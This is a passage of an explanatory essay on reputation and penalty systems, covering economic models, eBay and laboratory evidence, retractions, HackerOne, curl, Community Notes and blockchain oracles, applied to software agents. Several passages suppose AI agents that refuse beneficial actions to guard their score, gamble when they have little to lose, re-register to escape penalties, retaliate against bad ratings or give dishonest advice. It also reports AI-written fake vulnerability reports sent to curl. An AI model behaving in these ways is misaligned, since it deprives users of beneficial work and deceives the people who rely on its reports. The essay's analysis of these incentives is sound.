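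Morris's adviser values its reputation only because it wants the customer to believe its advice on a second decision. With the numbers in the table, a good adviser stays honest until the second decision matters about 12 times as much as the first. Beyond that point, it sometimes advises against a library it believes is good. This makes a recommendation to buy even more suspicious, so biased advisers also have less reason to make one. Morris proves that when the second decision is important enough, the first round of advice contains no information.

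Advice is certain to break down completely only when the current decision is relatively unimportant, which limits the damage. Reputation can also help in this model, because a biased adviser may sometimes give honest advice to protect its standing, and the customer may learn whom to trust before the second decision. These benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from lost honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

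Morris identifies several conditions under which advisers can still be honest. An adviser that can later prove what evidence it had can show that it reported truthfully. For a software agent, a log of the tests it ran might serve as proof, as long as the agent cannot choose which tests to record. Honesty is also possible in the simple two-answer case if biases in both directions are equally likely, because neither answer then suggests a particular bias. Customers could also commit in advance to paying for accurate advice, which requires an outcome that both sides can verify.

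Reputational pressure can also push people towards apparently "politically incorrect" statements. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) studies professionals and experts who make them.

### The mechanic who avoids a needed repair

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a market in which concern for reputation destroys all the benefits of trade. A mechanic serves a long line of motorists, each of whom decides once whether to hire. Half the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, but only the mechanic can tell which. Later motorists can see which repairs the mechanic made, but not whether the cars needed them. A bad mechanic replaces every engine. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants and also cares about future business.

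Suppose the motorist and the good mechanic each gain 1 from the right repair, lose 2 from the wrong one, and get 0 if the motorist stays away. If everyone knew that the mechanic was good, motorists would always come and the mechanic would always make the right repair.

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad. If good mechanics are honest, each engine replacement doubles the odds that this one is bad, because a bad mechanic always replaces the engine and an honest one does so half the time. After seven replacements in a row, the chance of a bad mechanic is 56%, and motorists would still gain by hiring. An eighth replacement would raise that chance to 72%, above the 67% at which motorists stop hiring.

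Consider a good mechanic who has made seven replacements in a row and whose next customer really does need an engine. Replacing it brings in 1 now and nothing afterwards. Doing a tune-up instead costs 2 now, but it proves that the mechanic isn't bad, so every later visit brings in 1. The unnecessary tune-up is the better choice if the mechanic's discount factor is above 0.75. With a gain of u from the right repair and a loss of w from the wrong one, this threshold is

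(u + w)/(2u + w),

according to Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, a set of lecture notes on these models.

Motorists can foresee that after seven engine replacements even a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs. That repair would be wrong half the time and leave the motorist 0.5 worse off on average, so nobody hires the mechanic after seven replacements. The seventh replacement then ends the business, which gives the mechanic a reason to avoid that one too, so motorists stop hiring after six. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first visit, so nobody ever hires the mechanic. The possibility that an honest mechanic sees eight cars in a row that need new engines is enough to cause this, although its probability is only 1 in 256.

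This version of the argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Without that assumption, the mechanic may get some work, but average earnings approach zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. Patience strengthens honesty in Shapiro's and Klein and Leffler's models, but here it makes the mechanic more willing to harm today's customer to protect future business.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, found that this result requires customers who are free to stay away. Any conduct that would attract them must also carry some risk of looking like a bad agent's. Doctors and stockbrokers can be in this position. A security agent that recommends an expensive rewrite might be too, if dishonest agents recommend rewrites to win more work.

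Publishing the results of repairs does not remove the effect unless the information is perfectly accurate. The market can still work if enough mechanics always make the right repair, whatever it does to their reputation. With the payoffs above, motorists will always hire if more than a third of mechanics do this. A few such mechanics make little difference, because the other good mechanics still have a reason to prove that they are not bad.

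*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* finds that letting customers forget old repairs does not prevent a bad outcome if their memory is still long. A short memory prevents it, but only because customers never learn enough to change their decisions, so reputation becomes useless.

Ely and Välimäki found that the losses are avoidable when customers also have long-term interests. The owner of a large fleet of cars, for example, could risk a few bad repairs to find out whether a mechanic is honest, while a motorist who visits once would pay for the whole test and only others would benefit. A second opinion could separate needed repairs from unnecessary ones more directly, but the second expert may also be afraid of looking dishonest. The Conversation's *How getting a second opinion can stop you being ripped off* points out that second opinions become useless when no expert dares to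 give honest advice. An inspector who earns nothing from the repair would have less reason to fear looking dishonest.

### Refusing risks worth taking

The mechanic turns down a useful repair because of what the repair would suggest about the mechanic's motives. An agent may also avoid a useful action because failure would damage its reputation too much.

Suppose an agent can install a software update that works 90% of the time. Users gain 100 if it works and lose 50 if it fails, so their average gain is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. The agent gains 1 point if the update works and loses 20 if it fails, which averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points, so it refuses. It would have to be more than 95% sure of success before acting, although users benefit on average whenever the chance is above a third. The agent's record shows failed updates but may not show refusals, even when refusing deprives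 users of an average gain of 85.

As with claims, a designer can correct this by setting the penalty in proportion to the harm, here 0.5 points. The designer has to estimate the benefit and harm of each type of action, and a single penalty for all failures would be wrong for most of them.

The designer could instead judge the agent's decision by what the agent knew at the time. This resembles a negligence rule in law, under which people pay for harm only if they took too little care, whereas strict liability makes them pay for any harm they cause. An agent judged this way would lose no reputation when a well-tested update failed, so it would install the update.

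Judging decisions in this way requires a record the agent cannot change afterwards, a standard of reasonable care, and a judge who can ignore the bad outcome. If the only evidence for the 90% is the agent's own estimate, the agent can exaggerate it to excuse a gamble. A system can discourage this by scoring the agent's estimates over many actions with a proper scoring rule. Even then, an agent that loses no reputation when a careful action fails has no reason to consider whether the action is worth the remaining risk. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, notes that the negligence rule can lead people to take part in risky activities too often, because those who take proper care do not pay for the harm that still occurs.

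### Gambling with little left to lose

Large penalties make agents with good reputations cautious, but they may have little effect on agents with poor ones. Suppose a risky action has a 60% chance of earning an agent 5 points, and the stated penalty for failure is 10. An agent with 10 points expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 and refuses. An agent with 2 points can lose no more than those 2, so it expects 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 2 = 2.2 and acts. Any agent with fewer than 7.5 points expects to gain by acting, and raising the stated penalty to 100 would not change that.

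Shavell analysed the same problem in law. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can pay only $30,000, and is therefore partly "judgment-proof". The other $70,000 has no effect on their decisions. Such people take part in dangerous activities too often, and they also take too little care. In Shavell's model, a person chooses a level of care x to minimise

x + p(x) × (the smaller of their assets and the harm),

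where p(x) is the chance of an accident. People with very few assets take no care at all, and care under strict liability increases with wealth.

For example, suppose that effort equivalent to $5,000 reduces the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 2%. The effort is worthwhile because it prevents $8,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, however, someone with $30,000 won't make the effort, because it reduces their expected payment by only 8% of $30,000, or $2,400. People take care only if they have at least $62,500. A negligence rule lowers this threshold to $50,000, because careful people avoid liability completely instead of only making it less likely.

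Judging conduct instead of outcomes could therefore reduce both excess caution and recklessness, although it would not affect the poorest agents. The benefit also depends on whether taking care requires money or only effort. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care requires money. The comparison between judging conduct and judging outcomes could therefore differ between an agent that pays for its tests out of its deposit and one that only spends effort.

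Requiring a minimum standing to act would keep out agents with too little to lose. In the example with a 10-point penalty, a minimum of 7.5 points would stop every agent that had a reason to gamble. But it would also stop agents below the minimum from taking beneficial actions. If points reflect the benefit and harm to others, an action with the same gain and loss but an 80% chance of success is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on average, and these agents could not take it.

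Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, weighs the harm that a minimum asset requirement prevents against the worthwhile activity it blocks. A minimum is worth imposing only if the average gain from an activity is less than the expected harm when people take no care. The best minimum is always lower than the full harm, because someone who can pay for almost all of the harm already has almost the right incentives. Excluding them prevents very little harm and sometimes blocks a worthwhile activity. For reputation systems, this suggests that an agent should not need a full 10 points to take an action that could lose it 10. A designer who sets a minimum also has to give newcomers a way to earn points through less risky work.

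Insurance lets people with few assets take part without leaving most of the harm they cause uncompensated. Someone with $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm faces an expected payment of $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, a fair premium is $5,000, so the person pays for more of the risk before deciding whether to go ahead. People with few assets have little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. For the person with $30,000 facing a liability of $100,000, 70% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses they would never have to bear.

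An established agent could insure a newcomer in a similar way by staking its own points on the newcomer's actions. Shavell's analysis suggests that this works well if the insurer can see how careful the newcomer is and charge accordingly. If it cannot, the newcomer has even less reason to be careful, because the insurer will bear the loss. Requiring a minimum standing may then be better.

Another remedy is to make a second party, such as an employer or a parent company, liable. This reduces risk to the extent that the second party has its own assets and can control the first party's actions. An AI agent's principal often meets both conditions, which is a further reason to record failures against the principal as well as the agent.

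None of these rules works on an agent that disappears before anyone can collect the penalty. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish people who cannot pay from people whom nobody catches. Earlier work had often treated the two groups as one. A minimum balance addresses inability to pay, but not whitewashing.

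## Evidence from traders and scientists

A reputation can deter misconduct only if its owner stands to lose enough, and in the models that amount is an assumption. Researchers have measured the loss for eBay sellers and for scientists who had to retract a paper. Most of these studies show what people lose after a failure, but far fewer show that the prospect of losing it changed anyone's behavior.

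### What a good record earns a seller

In the early 2000s, eBay listings showed the seller's score, which was the number of traders who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively. Sellers with high scores often got better prices, but they may also have written better listings or sold better goods. In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) separated the effect of reputation from these other differences with the help of co-author John Swanson, who sold vintage postcards and had a score above 2,000 with one negative rating.

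Swanson sorted postcards into 200 pairs of similar lots. He randomly chose one lot in each pair to sell under his own established account and sold the other under one of seven new accounts without ratings. He gave buyers the same service under every account. Excluding two pairs affected by a pricing mistake, he sold 63% of the lots listed under the established account and 56% of those listed under the new ones. After adjusting for unsold lots, buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more, or about $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99.

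The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to 19% more. Some buyers' past experience with Swanson may also explain part of the premium. His earlier customers made up 24% of the bidders on his established account's lots but only 11% on the new accounts' lots, counting each bidder once per lot.

A seller who took $15 for a lot and sent nothing would gain at most $15, about the premium on 12 lots. Swanson listed dozens of items a week, so if one fraud had destroyed his reputation, it would soon have cost him more than it brought in. But a single complaint may do very little damage. In a second experiment, the researchers bought from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold 35 more matched pairs. The accounts without complaints sold 16 lots and those with complaints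 sold 14. The account with complaints did better in 11 pairs, and the other did better in 9.

With only 35 pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Buyers did have reason to care about complaints. In earlier eBay data, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating on 0.71% of their next sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with one earlier complaint. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and didn't click through to the complaints. They cite an early version of a study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, which found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it in 2003.

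### After the first complaint

The final version of that study, *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010), follows individual eBay sellers over time. A seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have about 122 after four weeks of growth, or about 72 after four weeks of decline.

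Later negative ratings did much less damage, but they arrived 25% faster than the first. Either buyers had become harsher or sellers had become less careful. To test the first explanation, Cabral and Hortacsu had a student compare the comments that came with first and second negative ratings, without knowing which was which. The student judged the second comment nastier in 51% of cases, about what chance would produce. Cabral and Hortacsu conclude that sellers made less effort once they had a less valuable reputation to protect.

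Sellers with lower reputations were also more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving, sellers received more complaints than their lifetime average. Both patterns fit the models in which an agent with little future business has little reason to behave well. But the complaints were not randomly assigned, so both patterns could have another cause. For example, a seller who fell ill or ran short of good stock might lose sales, disappoint buyers and then quit without considering the value of a reputation.

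### A market with a known last round

Laboratory experiments can test the effect of future losses more directly. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) divided 144 students among three kinds of market, each lasting 30 rounds. In every round, a buyer decided whether to send a seller 35 cents for an item. If the buyer did not buy, each kept 35 cents. If the buyer paid and the seller shipped the item, both ended up with 50 cents. If the seller kept the money without shipping, the seller ended up with 70 cents and the buyer with nothing.

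In the first market, buyers met a different seller each time and knew nothing about the seller's past. In the second, they also met a different seller each time but could see every earlier shipping decision. In the third, the same two students traded with each other throughout. *Trust among Internet Traders*, a companion paper by the same three economists from the same year, gives the average rates of buying and shipping:

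| Market | Buyers who bought | Sellers who then shipped | Possible trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, no record | 37% | 39% | 14% |
| Strangers, public record | 56% | 73% | 41% |
| Same partner | 83% | 87% | 72% |

A buyer needs at least a 70% chance of delivery to gain from buying, so on average buyers gained only in the two markets where they knew the seller's past. With a public record, buyers bought 65% of the time from sellers who had shipped their last order and 33% of the time from those who had not.

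The students knew that the market would close after round 30. Trade in both markets with records stayed fairly steady until the last two rounds and then collapsed. The payoffs and the available information were the same as before, but sellers no longer had future sales to lose. This is strong evidence that the prospect of losing business kept many of them honest. Some sellers shipped even in the last round, so that prospect was not the only reason for honesty.

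The public record worked less well than a lasting partnership, although both gave buyers a full history. Bolton and colleagues attribute the difference to who benefits when a buyer trusts a seller. Buyers who bought from a seller without a history earned 31 cents on average, less than the 35 cents from not buying, and what they learned mostly helped other buyers. In a partnership, the same buyer could use that knowledge in the next round. Buyers cheated by one seller also became less willing to buy from others, so part of the damage from cheating in the public market fell on other sellers.

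These results come from favourable conditions. The computer recorded every shipment truthfully, and no student could open a new account. On real platforms, traders write the ratings themselves and may have reasons not to be frank.

### Ratings under threat of retaliation

Until 2007, eBay buyers and sellers rated each other, and each rating appeared as soon as one of them submitted it. A seller could therefore wait for the buyer's rating and answer in kind. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, examined 700,000 transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007 and found several signs of this:

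- Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already done so, and 51% of the time otherwise.
- The two ratings agreed much more closely when the seller rated second. The correlation was 0.88, compared with 0.35 when the buyer rated second.
- When both sides left a bad or neutral rating or later withdrew one, the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases.
- Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one.

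Retaliation could also get a complaint removed, because eBay deleted ratings if both sides agreed. In an earlier draft, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2010) reported that traders withdrew about 27% of the negative ratings that sellers gave in retaliation for a negative one, but only about 3% of negative ratings that were not retaliatory.

Buyers had good reason to stay silent, especially since many also sold on eBay and needed a clean record. Dellarocas and Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of transactions. In a sample from the American site, only 1.4% of buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or later withdrawn. Sales that left a buyer dissatisfied were therefore far more common than sales that hurt the seller's reputation.

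One remedy is to hide both ratings until both sides have submitted them or the deadline has passed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, introduced this rule in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but average ratings barely changed and programmers received fewer ratings. MercadoLivre in Brazil used a similar rule, and almost 19% of its buyers' ratings were neutral, negative or withdrawn. Bolton and colleagues caution that Brazilian trading customs or postal services might explain part of the difference from other countries.

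Another remedy is to let only buyers rate. Amazon's German site worked this way, and buyers there rated roughly 40% of transactions, about half the share on eBay. Removing the threat of retaliation also removes the exchange of favours that leads people to report good sales. eBay compromised by keeping mutual ratings and letting buyers add a separate detailed rating that a seller could not trace and answer.

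### Scores that rise until they mean little

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2019) describes a large online labour market where preventing retaliation did not keep ratings honest. Employers and freelancers could not see each other's ratings before submitting their own, yet the share of freelancers' ratings with the full five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years.

Better work could explain some of the increase. To find out how much, Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the written comment, then applied it to later reviews. The comments had become more favourable, but the star ratings had risen much more. The researchers attribute over half of the increase to employers' lower standards. Their earlier draft, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), put the share at 35–45% or more, so the figure depends on the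 method.

The platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. Over ten months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Among employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28% gave four or more stars in public. Some told the platform they feared a hostile reaction, and others did not want to damage the freelancer's prospects.

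The platform then began publishing averages of the private ratings, grouped so that freelancers usually could not tell who gave which score. Private ratings immediately started to rise, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Anonymity protected employers from most retaliation, but a low rating from them could now lose a freelancer work.

Filippas and colleagues explain the steady rise as a feedback loop. When most freelancers have five stars, four stars looks bad and makes a freelancer less likely to be hired. Employers who don't want to harm a freelancer give five, which makes four look even worse. The published version, *Reputation Inflation* (2022), reports rising ratings in five online marketplaces.

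A designer who raises a penalty may also lower the chance that it is imposed, but the basic deterrence condition treats the loss and the chance of being caught as independent. Suppose a bad rating costs a freelancer $100 and employers give one after 40% of bad jobs, for an expected loss of $40. If doubling the cost to $200 made employers so reluctant to give bad ratings that they did so after only 15% of bad jobs, the expected loss would fall to $30.

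### What scientists lose after a retraction

A scientific paper is a claim with its author's name on it, and a retraction is a public finding that readers should no longer rely on the paper. The retracted paper naturally loses citations. Citations to the author's earlier papers are a better measure of lost reputation, because the contents of those papers have not changed.

*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared earlier papers by scientists who had a retraction with closely matched papers by other scientists. After the retraction, citations to each earlier paper fell by an average of 6.9% a year relative to the matched papers. An author whose earlier work attracted 400 citations a year would lose about 28 in the first year. The loss affected papers up to ten years old.

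Authors who reported the error themselves suffered no such loss, so a scientist who discovers a mistake seems to risk little by admitting it. But people who report their own errors have usually made honest ones, so we can't conclude from this comparison that a fraudster would escape the penalty by confessing.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The Career Effects of Scandal*, compared scientists who had retractions with scientists who had none, and found a similar average loss of 10% in citations to earlier work. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones after misconduct, but the study found no difference between the two groups after honest mistakes.

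In *The Reverse Matthew Effect* (2019), Jin, Jones and colleagues found that retractions did little damage to the earlier work of eminent co-authors, while less eminent authors lost substantially, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. The study's proposed explanation is that readers put more blame on the author they think is more likely to have made the error. Suppose readers think an eminent author has a 2% chance of making a serious error and an unknown author has a 20% chance. If exactly one of them made the error, readers should be about 92% sure that it was the unknown author. If both authors were unknown, each would get half of the blame.

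These two results on eminence seem to conflict, possibly because misconduct investigations often name the person responsible, so readers have less need to guess who was at fault. In a team of software agents, a log of which agent made each claim could similarly keep newcomers from being blamed for an established agent's mistake.

*Characterizing the Effect of Retractions on Publishing Careers* (Memon, Makovi and AlShebli, 2025) found that authors often stopped publishing around the time of a retraction, particularly if they had little experience or the retraction drew wide attention.

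These studies compare scientists' careers after a retraction. None of them shows that scientists check their work more carefully because they fear one. A large penalty may deter very little if most flawed papers are never retracted. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to test whether errors became rarer when the penalty or the chance of discovery rose.

### Differences between people and software agents

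A scientist's name is tied to a degree, an employer and decades of papers, while an operator can often register an agent again under a new name. The loss of citations to old papers also depends on readers believing that the same person produced all the work. Customers can't assume this kind of continuity in an agent whose model may have changed.

An eBay seller's trade shrank over several weeks after a complaint. A software agent could complete thousands of jobs before the first customer noticed a fault, so a decline that slow would come too late to offset the gains from cheating.

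Human markets also rely on motives that software may lack. In the laboratory, sellers shipped 39% of orders even when they had no reputation to protect, and about 70% of eBay traders left ratings without being paid. An agent that only maximises its earnings would not ship or leave ratings under these conditions.

Software customers might avoid some human weaknesses, because they could rate every job and read every complaint, whereas eBay's buyers apparently left some complaints unopened. But an operator could program an agent to retaliate against every bad rating within seconds, and a language model trained to be agreeable might give five stars as readily as a sympathetic employer.

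## Platforms that penalise contributors for failed claims

A dissatisfied eBay buyer could choose not to leave feedback, and the seller's record then didn't show the buyer's dissatisfaction. In a bug bounty, however, a company pays outsiders to find security flaws, and it has to decide whether a reported flaw is real before it pays. On HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for many companies, each decision also changes the reporter's standing.

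### Points for valid and invalid reports

A new HackerOne account starts with 100 reputation points. HackerOne's *Reputation* lists how the company's decision on a report changes that total:

| Decision | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Valid | +7 |
| Duplicate of a valid report that was not yet public | Usually +2 |
| Informative, but nothing to fix | 0 |
| Not applicable | −5 |
| Duplicate of a flaw already made public | −5 |
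| Spam | −10 |

With a gain of 7 and a loss of 5, a reporter who cares only about points should submit any report that is more than 42% likely to be valid. A paid bounty adds at least another 10 points, which lowers this threshold to 23% or less. The total cannot fall below zero, so a reporter with zero points loses no points for an invalid report.

HackerOne therefore also calculates Signal, which HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines as the average change in reputation per report, excluding duplicates, informative reports and those the reporter withdrew. The highest possible Signal is 7. If all of a reporter's invalid reports were marked "not applicable", a Signal of 0 means that 42% of the reports were valid, 1 means 50% and 3 means 67%.

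Each company can set a minimum Signal between −1 and 7. The usual default is 0, according to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, and only a minority of active researchers score above 3. The requirement covers the past 365 days, so a bad report stops counting after a year.

Reporters below the minimum get three trial reports in total, across all the companies whose minimum they miss. According to HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, they have to wait up to 90 days after the third, but a single valid report to any company restores all three at once. Three reports every 90 days is the same average pace as the earlier rule of one every 30 days, but people who find real flaws no longer have to wait. Reporters must also verify their identity before submitting to a paying programme, which makes whitewashing harder.

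The Node.js project, which maintains widely used software for running JavaScript, received more than 30 vulnerability reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, more than its security team could handle. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the project first required a Signal of at least 1 but still let newcomers submit a few reports. In February it ended this exception, and researchers without a record now have to contact the team through a chat group.

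### Do the penalties reduce invalid reports?

When HackerOne introduced reputation, an average of 19% of the reports on its platform were valid, according to HackerOne's *Introducing Reputation*. At Facebook, the share was under 5%. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) cites later HackerOne figures, in which invalid reports fell from 54% of submissions to about 25% after the platform introduced measures such as Signal requirements and limits on how often people could report.

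The drop is large, but HackerOne measured it without a comparison group. The percentage also doesn't show how many valid reports the platform lost. Suppose 100 reports include 46 valid ones, and new rules reduce the total to 40, of which 30 are valid. The invalid share falls from 54% to 25%, but companies learn of 16 fewer real flaws.

Laszka and colleagues modelled this trade-off. A hacker spends time looking for possible flaws and can spend more time checking them. Valid reports earn a bounty and invalid ones carry no penalty, so the hacker does best by submitting every possible flaw without checking any, and the company pays to review them all.

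The model compares three remedies. The company can require a minimum accuracy, as Signal requirements do, or limit the number of reports. It can also raise bounties and deduct money for each invalid report, which gives every report a stake. In a numerical example, one in five possible flaws is real, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, and reading any report costs it 1. The best version of each remedy improves the company's result by these amounts:

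| Remedy | All hackers equally good at checking | Some hackers worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works better than a minimum accuracy when hackers differ in how much checking costs them, because each can decide how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose an invalid report costs the hacker $50. If a possible flaw has an 80% chance of being a false alarm, the expected deduction for submitting it unchecked is $40. A hacker who can check it for $10 will do so, and one who would need $60 worth of time will submit it unchecked. A minimum accuracy would hold both to the same standard.

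In the example with equally skilled hackers, the best minimum accuracy is 74%. On HackerOne, that would correspond to a Signal of about 3.9 if every failure deducted 5 points, a level few researchers reach. The 74% minimum depends on the example's assumptions, so it is not a guide to what a real company should require. In the model, strict rules combined with low bounties can also drive hackers away entirely.

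### The flood of AI-written reports to curl

The hackers in this model have to spend time finding possible flaws. Language models reduced that effort to almost nothing. Among the projects most affected was curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on up to 30 billion devices and services. It paid between $500 and $10,000 for a real vulnerability. According to its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, about one report in six used to be genuine, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 was. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts Stenberg's example of a report from May 2025 that included a detailed but fake debugging session and attributed the flaw to a function that did not exist in curl.

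Stenberg tried several penalties and checks. He used a form to ask reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl stopped paying for reports at the start of February 2026.

The project also moved its reporting to GitHub and regretted it within weeks. In *curl security moves again* (2026), Stenberg complains that GitHub offered no way to publish reports marked as invalid. He wanted every report made public once the team had dealt with it, and expected that projects would increasingly need to consider how reporters had behaved elsewhere. In March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

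The reports then improved sharply. By April, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), 15–16% were genuine vulnerabilities, about the same as before the flood, although nearly all reporters now used AI. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation than anything curl did, including ending the bounty, which removed the reward for a lucky guess. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg that they saw the same trend.

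A penalty for false claims does not limit true ones, and both can overwhelm a small team. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg, 2026). At 30 reports a month and a success rate of 15%, the team would have to confirm and fix four or five vulnerabilities and read about 25 other reports.

The curl maintainers responded by refusing all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg (2026), in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, says the relief was almost immediate and they could finally work on features again. They feared a very large number of reports when they reopened, but the first week brought seven, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week, August 8, 2026*). The pause gave the team a rest but did not make the software safer. In October, curl was preparing to release fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, including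 a serious one.

### Community Notes on X

A curl report goes to a few experts who can run the code, whereas the Community Notes programme on the social network X relies on volunteers. They write short notes on posts they think are misleading and rate one another's notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. Other notes are marked "Not Helpful" or stay undecided because they have too few ratings or support from only one side.

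Twitter (now X) announced in 2022 that new members would start with a rating score of zero and need five points before they could write notes. The score rises by one when a member's rating matches a note's eventual status and falls by one when it does not, or by two if the member rated the note as helpful and it ends up Not Helpful.

Writers have a separate score, the number of their notes that became Helpful minus the number that became Not Helpful. Undecided notes leave it unchanged. X warns writers when two of their last five decided notes are Not Helpful, and suspends their right to write notes when three are. Someone with more Not Helpful notes than Helpful ones can lose that right after one more Not Helpful note.

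A suspended writer can return by rating other people's notes well, which provides fresh evidence of their judgement. After a first suspension, the writer has to gain five more rating points, so someone with 12 would need to reach 17. After a second, someone with 12 would usually need 22.

Twitter found the entry requirement useful enough to extend it to existing members. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the company as saying, without giving figures, that average note quality had risen considerably. Even if that is right, quality may have risen because the requirement kept out poor writers, not because anyone became more careful for fear of losing points.

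Since 2025, X has also let developers enrol AI systems as writers. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reports that these systems have to earn the right to write and that X scores their notes the same way as human ones. X labels the notes as AI-written and allows them only on posts for which people have requested a note. The AI writers cannot rate notes, as Analytics India Magazine reported, so a developer can't use a group of them to vote for one another.

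R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* compares the two kinds of writer, using about 424,000 notes from September 2025 to March 2026:

| | AI writers | Human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all notes | 7.4% | 92.6% |
| Notes that X showed publicly | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Helpful notes among those with a decision | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per successful note | 304 | 908 |

These figures imply that only about 13% of human notes received a decision, and only about 4% were judged Not Helpful. Roughly 96% of human notes and about 98% of AI notes therefore drew no penalty, whatever their quality.

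If each of a human writer's decided notes had an independent 68.5% chance of success, the writer would have about an 18% chance of three or more failures in any five, enough for a suspension. At the AI writers' average success rate, the chance would be about 1%.

The comparison is not entirely fair to people, because AI writers cover a different selection of posts and can only submit notes on posts they call misleading. But AI writers did better in every subject area that R Street Institute examined. The seven busiest AI writers each wrote more than 2,000 notes, and each had at least 86% of its decided notes rated Helpful. Two weaker accounts, with success rates of 32% and 46%, wrote only 101 and 217 notes respectively. A working penalty would produce this pattern, but the developers of the weaker accounts may simply have given up.

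The volunteers' verdict can be wrong, and people may try to influence it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that became Helpful about three hours after its author proposed it. The account it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram followers to vote it down. About a day later, the note had lost its Helpful status and returned to undecided, so its writer lost the credit for it. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the change. Columbia Journalism Review found at least 20 similar appeals by that account and another.

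### Oracles that let token holders decide

Prediction markets pay out according to what happened, so they need definite answers. Markets that run on a blockchain, a shared ledger without a central operator, often get these answers from an oracle, a system that reports facts about the outside world. The oracles Augur and UMA have holders of their own tokens settle disagreements, and they slash the stakes of those who back the losing answer.

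In Augur, somebody first stakes tokens on an answer. Anyone who disagrees can challenge it by staking tokens on another answer, and the challenge succeeds once that answer holds twice as much as all the others combined. Suppose the first reporter stakes 100 tokens on "yes". A challenger needs 200 on "no", and supporters of "yes" then need to add 300, for a total of 400, to reverse the result. If nobody challenges again, those who chose "no" lose their 200 tokens. Augur's second version destroys 40 of these and gives the other 160 to those who chose "yes", a 40% return on their 400.

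If the tokens staked on a challenge reach 2.5% of all tokens, Augur splits into separate versions, one for each answer. Token holders have to choose a version and cannot switch later. The designers expect traders to avoid a version that got the facts wrong, which would make its tokens nearly worthless. Like the loss of a reputation, this penalty works only if future customers care about the wrong answer.

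On UMA, one person proposes an answer and posts a bond. If others dispute the answer, token holders vote in secret and then reveal their votes. Under the staking rules that UMA introduced in 2023, voters who are on the losing side or fail to vote lose 0.1% of their staked tokens, which go to those who voted with the majority.

A dispute in March 2025 showed how little such penalties can deter. Polymarket, a prediction market that uses UMA, had taken about $7 million in trades on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. No deal had been signed, but UMA's voters decided on "yes". According to news reports at the time, one holder cast about 5 million tokens from three accounts, around a quarter of the vote. Polymarket conceded that the result contradicted its clarification of the question, but refused to refund anyone.

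If that holder had lost, the penalty would have been about 5,000 tokens, which is tiny compared with the sums at stake in the market. Because "yes" won, those who had voted "no" were penalised instead. A quarter of the votes could not decide the result alone, so many others must have voted the same way. Some may have believed the answer, and others may have expected it to win and wanted to avoid a penalty, like the auditor who approves a flawed segment to match the majority.

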